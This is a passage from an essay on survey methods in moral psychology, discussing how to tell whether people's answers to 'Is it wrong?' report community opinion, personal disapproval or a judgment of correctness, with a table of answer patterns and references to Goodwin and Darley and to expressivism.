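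Telling people what the majority thinks might also change how they understand the question. Beebe summarises later work by Goodwin and Darley (2012), in which people rated moral statements as more objective when they thought others agreed with them. A villager who first treated consent as a matter of taste might treat it as a matter of fact after hearing that nearly everyone agrees, and her second answer would then be a poor guide to what she meant by her first.

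### Putting all three questions to the same people

Researchers could ask the same people all three questions about the same acts, then compare each person's answers instead of only the totals. None of the studies described here did this. Bašić and Verrina came close by asking people in Cologne for both society's opinion and their own, but not what was really right.

Suppose the pollster asks each villager "Is it wrong?" about a single act, then asks whether most neighbours disapprove of it, and then whether the villager disapproves of it. These are the possible patterns of answers.

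| Neighbours disapprove? | You disapprove? | Is it wrong? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | She is reporting the community's view, or believes the act is wrong but has no feeling against it |
| Yes | No | No | She is reporting her own view or what she thinks is correct |
| No | Yes | Yes | She is reporting her own view or what she thinks is correct |
| No | Yes | No | She is reporting the community's view, or dislikes the act without thinking it wrong |
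| Yes | Yes | Yes | Any of the three |
| No | No | No | Any of the three |

(People could also answer yes to both of the more specific questions and no to "Is it wrong?", or the reverse. That would suggest that they had judged correctness separately, had misread something, or had changed their minds.)

The most useful villagers are those who think their neighbours disapprove but don't disapprove themselves. If all 30 who disapprove also think that most of their neighbours do, there are 60 of them. In the case where the two readings are equally common, 30 of these 60 answer "wrong". The pollster could then identify those 30, which she can't do from the totals.

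She could also ask people to predict how the others will answer "Is it wrong?", and pay them for accuracy. Krupka and Weber paid people to match one another, which also encourages them to think about the group, but here people would give their predictions and their own answers separately. If their answers match their predictions even on acts where their private attitudes differ from those predictions, they are probably treating the question as one about the community. A match alone isn't enough to show this, because people often assume that others share their views.

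People who answer several similar questions in a row may try to be consistent, or may exaggerate the differences because they assume the researcher expects some. To check for this, the pollster could vary the order and compare the results with those of groups who answered only one question. She should also ask some people the same question twice. In test-retest studies, people often changed their answers even when the question stayed the same, so a difference between two wordings means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeated answers to the same question.

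Sentiment and correctness would be the hardest to separate, because people usually disapprove of what they think is wrong. The pollster would have to look for exceptions. Tomas enjoyed the cruel joke about a guest's stammer but thought that nobody should have told it. Asking whether he liked the joke would show that his moral answer wasn't a report of his enjoyment, but it could still be only a report of his disapproval.

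A researcher could also ask respondents whether they might be mistaken. Someone making a claim about what is correct should be able to imagine getting it wrong, while someone only reporting a feeling has little to be mistaken about. In the first two of Goodwin and Darley's three experiments, 157 responses to ethical statements got the top score for objectivity, but only one came from a participant who said that she herself might be in error. The rest said that the person who disagreed with them was surely mistaken. But Goodwin and Darley had chosen issues on which people had strong views, so more people might have admitted doubt about harder cases.

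Respondents who admit they might be mistaken could still be expressing an attitude. On Blackburn's expressivist account, a person can say this because she worries that her attitude wouldn't survive better information. If expressivists are right, thinking that an act is wrong is a kind of disapproval, so no wording could completely separate the two. The pollster could still find out whether people had distinguished their moral disapproval from their likes, their interests and their neighbours' opinions.
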